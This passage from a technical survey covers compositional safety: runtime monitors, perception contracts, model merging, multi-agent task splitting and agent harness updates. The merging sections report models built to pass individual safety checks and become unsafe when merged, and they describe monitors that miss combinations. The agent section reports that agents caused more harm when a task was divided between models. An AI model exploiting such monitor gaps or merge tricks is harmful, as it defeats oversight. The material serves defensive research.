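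Making a monitor more cautious also produces more false alarms. Ruchkin and colleagues did this by penalising overconfidence more heavily when they calibrated each monitor. On the underwater vehicle, this removed the combined monitor's overconfidence. On the car, the largest overestimate stayed at about 18 percentage points, because the motion monitor had become less cautious in the cases where it was more than 90 per cent confident. The researchers suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than as the final check on safety.

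### Late alarms and safe fallbacks

An alarm can also come too late. A car's perception system might process ten images a second. At 108 kilometres an hour, the car travels 3 metres between images. If the monitor needs six more images to detect that the network has missed an obstacle, the car travels 18 metres before it starts to brake. Comparing successive images reduces false alarms but adds to the delay. The monitor has no correct answer to check the network's output against, so it relies on indirect signs such as disagreement between sensors or objects that vanish from one image to the next.

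The system then needs a safe fallback. TaxiNet's guard tries up to ten images, and if they all fail the check, Pasareanu suggests in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that the pilot take control. The 2023 analysis puts the chance of ten failures in a row at around one in a million over a short run, but it again assumes that each image passes or fails independently. In thick fog, if the first image fails, the next nine may well fail too, and the pilot would have to take over when visibility is poor.

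*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a stricter fallback for robots that take their plans from a language model. A monitor checks conditions before and after each action. If one fails, the robot halts and the monitor rejects every later action, so the language model can't override the halt. Halting is sensible for a robot arm at a workbench, but it could be dangerous for a car in fast traffic, and an underwater vehicle that halts may be lost.

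### Perception contracts

Recent work offers a less drastic response than stopping, called a *perception contract*. It specifies the set of outputs that the perception network may produce for each true state of the system. The network's output must always stay within the set for the current state (*conformance*), and the controller must keep the system safe whichever output in that set it receives (*correctness*). The conditions extracted for TaxiNet achieve correctness in the model, but nobody has proved conformance.

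Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use such contracts while a car is driving. The true state is unknown, so they work backwards from the network's current output to find which states could have produced it under the contract. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of these states. For example, if the network reports that the car in front is 40 metres away, and the true distance could be anywhere from 30 to 45 metres, the controller acts as if it were 30.

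Miao and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, in various kinds of weather, on 45 scenarios in which the original system had broken a safety rule. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them, and the corrected drives took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. They attribute the violations in the other 12 to lack of conformance, meaning that another neural network, which they had trained to estimate the set of possible states, did not always include the true one. The method avoids most unnecessary stops, but it depends on an interface assumption that they could test and could not prove.

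Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address a separate difficulty, changes in conditions, in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They replace each measured error rate with a range. TaxiNet's rate of 30.4 per cent, for instance, would become roughly 29 to 32 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A model checker finds the highest failure probability that any rates within the ranges could produce. Engineers then collect data in a new environment and estimate the probability that its true rates also lie within the ranges. This gives a two-part guarantee, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the system is safe at least 99 per cent of the time here". If the new environment is very different, the 90 per cent figure falls. Wider ranges make it easier for a new environment to fit, but they lower the 99 per cent figure.

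Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated route-following task and on a version of the car on the hill in which the car finds its position from images. The method reliably distinguished familiar environments from altered ones. They run this check before deployment, so detecting a sudden change during operation would still require a monitor.

For some visual changes, proved bounds can replace recorded ones. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) models how the image changes with the state of the system, including geometric uncertainty in what the camera sees. It then computes an over-approximation of all the states the system can reach. Unlike the ranges from the A9, these bounds don't depend on which images someone collected. But they hold only for images that the geometric model can produce, so they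 don't cover fog or glare, which aren't geometric changes.

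## Assembly tests: parts that pass alone and fail together

Parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together because their abilities combine. Suppose one software agent can read a company's customer records, and another can send email outside the company. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this observation into a theorem. A system has a set of capabilities and a list of rules, each of which states that certain capabilities together produce another. The *closure* of a set, written cl, is the set plus everything that the rules can eventually produce from it. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The smallest counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and the forbidden f, and one rule, by which u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Then

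cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but the pair is not. This couldn't happen if every rule needed just one capability, because one agent or the other could already produce each thing the pair could.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians knew of the same effect, and security researchers have long studied attackers who combine permissions. Spera applies it to AI agents and concludes that checking components individually gives no formal guarantee about the system they form. This conclusion is true of checks that ignore how components combine, but too strong for contracts that describe how they combine. If one agent's contract forbids it to pass customer records to any agent that can send email, and someone proves that it complies, the system never combines access to those records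 with the ability to send email.

Checking a combined set is cheap, since the time needed grows only in proportion to the number and size of the rules. Writing down the rules is harder. Nobody has a complete list of what a trained network could do with another system's help, and the check can't find a danger that depends on a missing rule. (Spera works at a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods.)

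To find out how common joint dependencies are, Spera examined 900 records of tasks that require several software tools. Of these, 42.6 per cent contained at least one step that needed two or more capabilities at once. The share was 47.4 per cent in ToolBench and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench, both public collections. The count includes harmless dependencies, such as a travel itinerary that needs both a flight booking and a hotel booking. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and Spera plans to repeat the count on two more collections with independent labels.

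### Better depth estimates, worse detection

*Fixes That Fail* traces how an upstream improvement harmed a detection system for self-driving cars. One network compares the images from two cameras and estimates each point's *disparity*, which is how far the point shifts between the images. Other networks use the resulting distances to detect cars and pedestrians. The conversion is

distance = C / disparity,

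where C depends on the cameras. If C is 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40. An estimate of 39 puts it at 10.3 metres, which is nearly right. A point 40 metres away has a disparity of 10, and an estimate of 9 puts it at 44.4 metres. The same error in disparity causes a far larger error in distance when the point is far away.

The original network, trained to minimise errors in distance, had an average disparity error of 1.28. Its replacement, trained to minimise errors in disparity, averaged 1.21. The improvement came from points within 20 metres. Beyond that, the error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2, and most cars are relatively far away. Even after the researchers retrained the car detector on the new estimates, its score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100. A second type of car detector also got slightly worse.

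The detectors relied on accurate distances to far-off objects, but the upstream test measured average disparity. A stronger contract, with a separate error limit for each range of distances, would have caught the problem. Repeating the detector's test after the change would also have caught it.

For pedestrians, only the repeated test would have been enough. The new estimates were better within 20 metres, the only range in which the researchers scored pedestrian detection, yet one detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. The researchers suspect that noisier data on distant pedestrians interfered with the detector's training. When they left those pedestrians out of the training data, the new estimates raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20.

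Adding parts can have a similar effect. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), a language-model agent that answers questions scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with every available component added. Both studies measured performance rather than safety.

### Merging removes the interface

Developers often combine language models by *merging* them. They train copies of one base model for different tasks, then add or average the weight changes. They can do the same with *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model. The result is a single network that contains none of the models testers checked, so the sequential rule does not apply.

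A network with two weights shows what can go wrong. Let

y = b × ReLU(a × x)

for x between 0 and 1. One model has a = 4 and b = ¼, and the other has a = ¼ and b = 4. Both output exactly x, so neither ever exceeds 1. Averaging their weights gives a = b = 2.125, and the merged model outputs about 4.5x. Each weight was safe only in combination with the other weight from the same model. Copies of one base model usually differ much less than this, but the same condition can fail.

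Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, used four standard methods to merge two copies of a small language model that had different safety training. One copy had learned to sort medical requests into four levels of harm, which it did with 77.0 per cent accuracy. The other had learned to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past safety training, and refused 88.0 per cent of them. The merged models judged harm with at most 12.9 per cent accuracy, which is worse than guessing, but a test of refusals alone would have missed this because they still refused 81 to 85 per cent of the disguised requests.

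The weight changes for refusal were four to five times larger than the other set, though the two didn't pull in opposite directions. Refusal training had also used about 29 times as many examples. When Choudhary and colleagues matched the amounts of data, three methods still reached at most 10.5 per cent accuracy. The fourth reached 20.0 per cent, but its model refused only 29.2 per cent of the disguised requests. Comparing the sizes of the changes would have given a warning, but only testing the merged model on both tasks could show what it had lost. The experiment covers one billion-parameter model and one pair of tasks.

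Adapters can interfere with each other too. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) merged four individually audited adapters. With the simplest merging method, the model's score fell from 70.7 to 60.3 per cent on school mathematics and from 62.8 to 44.5 per cent on programming. Two other methods kept the mathematics score within the margin of error. Including a defective adapter roughly doubled the loss in mathematics, so auditing each adapter is worthwhile, but the merged model still needs to be tested.

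That experiment measured ability, but combining parts can also make a model less safe. In one set of tests in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026), combining a safety adapter with adapters for specialist subjects raised the rate of harmful responses by 12 percentage points on average, and by 30 in the worst combination. Results varied widely, and the safety adapter may have caused part of the increase, because its training data encouraged the most strongly aligned base model to comply.

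Merging often doesn't make models less safe. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairings of five task-specific models, and the merged models complied with almost no plainly harmful requests. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) added a mathematics skill to three base models. The two with strong safety training became no less safe on a fixed list of harmful requests, but the third, which had weaker safety training, complied more often than before.

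The fixed list was a poor test. The two strong base models had looked about equally safe on it, but when Ma and colleagues used prompts that adapt to the model under test, merged versions of one complied with 28 to 38 per cent of requests, and merged versions of the other with at most 12 per cent. The first base model was vulnerable before merging, so the assembly did not cause the problem. The model's original safety check missed the vulnerability, which a harder test would have found.

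These merges were also well-intentioned, but according to *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), someone can deliberately produce models that pass safety checks individually and become unsafe when merged. So anyone who merges models from strangers needs to test the merged model.

### Experts that stay separate

Another way to combine models is to keep their specialised parts separate. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, trained *experts* for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. A small network called a *router* sets how much each expert contributes to processing each piece of text. For comparison, the team also averaged the weights of separately trained models. The safety score combines five benchmarks, and higher is better.

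| Model | Safety score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics expert | 75.4 | 39.3 |
| Code expert | 75.3 | 38.8 |
| Tool-use expert | 79.1 | 37.2 |
| Safety expert | 94.6 | 35.6 |
| All experts with a router | 94.0 | 49.1 |
| Averaged weights | 78.5 | 36.9 |
| Averaged weights, with extra training on mathematics and code | 9.1 | 6.5 |

The assembled model scored nearly as well as the safety expert, although the other experts were much less safe alone. Averaging the weights lost most of that advantage. In the last row, averaging produced a model that barely worked, probably because the extra training had moved the models' weights too far apart.

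With a router, safety depends on the safety expert having enough influence over the response to a harmful request. It mostly did. When Morrison and colleagues let only one expert act at a time, the safety score fell to 86.5, and with two it was 91.9. These scores are benchmark averages, so the router may still handle some individual requests badly.

Morrison and colleagues also tested the whole model with older and newer versions of its code and mathematics experts. The newer code expert lowered the model's safety score from 94.3 to 94.0, and the newer mathematics expert raised it from 92.9 to 94.0. Neither change matters much, but the researchers could not have learned that by testing each new expert alone. Developers have to retrain the router after each upgrade, so replacing one expert can change how much influence all the others have.

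### Agents that divide the work

An agent system may split a task between several language models. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave computer-operating models 300 tasks with harmless instructions but a danger in the surroundings, such as a fraudulent website. Working alone, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one of three attempts on 73.0 per cent of tasks. The figure rose to 92.7 per cent when GPT-5 divided the tasks into steps for Claude to carry out, and to about 91 per cent when Claude filled both roles.

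The model that carries out the steps needs enough context to recognise harm, and dividing the task removes some of that context. Ding and colleagues found that Claude could not work out the user's original aim even from all the steps together. Claude also failed on most tasks when it had the full request, so a contract requiring the first model to pass on the full request each time may not be enough. The single model could take at most 15 steps per task and the divided system up to 25, so some of the divided system's extra harm may have come from having more steps to finish.

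Safety can also depend on the *harness*, the software that gives a language model its instructions, memory and tools. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 pairings of harness and model and found that neither part alone determined how safe the agent was.

Where parts communicate through a fixed protocol, researchers can formally check the boundary between them. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) modelled eight combinations of protocols and found counterexamples to 30 of 43 security requirements at the boundaries between protocols. In one case, the first protocol didn't protect the content of messages, and the second didn't limit how much authority one agent could hand to another. Together, these gaps let an agent gain authority in a way that didn't appear in either protocol alone. A contract for the boundary would have to state which side enforces each limit.

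### Rechecking after every change

Some agents update their own instructions, memory and tools as they work. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that matches Spera's smallest case. One update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. An existing rule gives authorised users access to stored accounts. Either update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the bank account.

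Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures among ordinary updates that nobody had designed to cause harm. They counted a pair of updates only if the original agent was safe and each update alone was safe and useful. For groups of three, every pair within the group also had to pass.

| Benchmark | Pairs unsafe together | Groups of three unsafe together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 | 15 of 138 |
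| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 3 of 578 |

The rates differ widely because the benchmarks select tasks differently, so they don't measure how often deployed agents fail. Testing every pair isn't enough, since it would have missed all 18 failures in the last column.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With three kinds of component and n versions of each, there are

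3n² + n³

combinations of two or three components of different kinds. That is 1,300 for ten versions of each and about a million for a hundred. At that point, a single new version adds another 10,200.

Retesting the whole agent after each update takes less work, but it reveals only the interactions that occur during the test. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a method of this kind let through 12 of the 43 unsafe pairs. Checking every action just before execution let through only one pair but added 80 to 140 seconds to each task.

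They propose a runtime monitor that keeps a list of combinations of components that might interact, and checks an action only when it involves every component in a listed combination. The monitor let through three of the 43 pairs, checked between a fifth and a third of actions, and added 20 to 33 seconds per task. A language model helps decide which combinations to list, and the monitor doesn't check any that the model wrongly leaves out.
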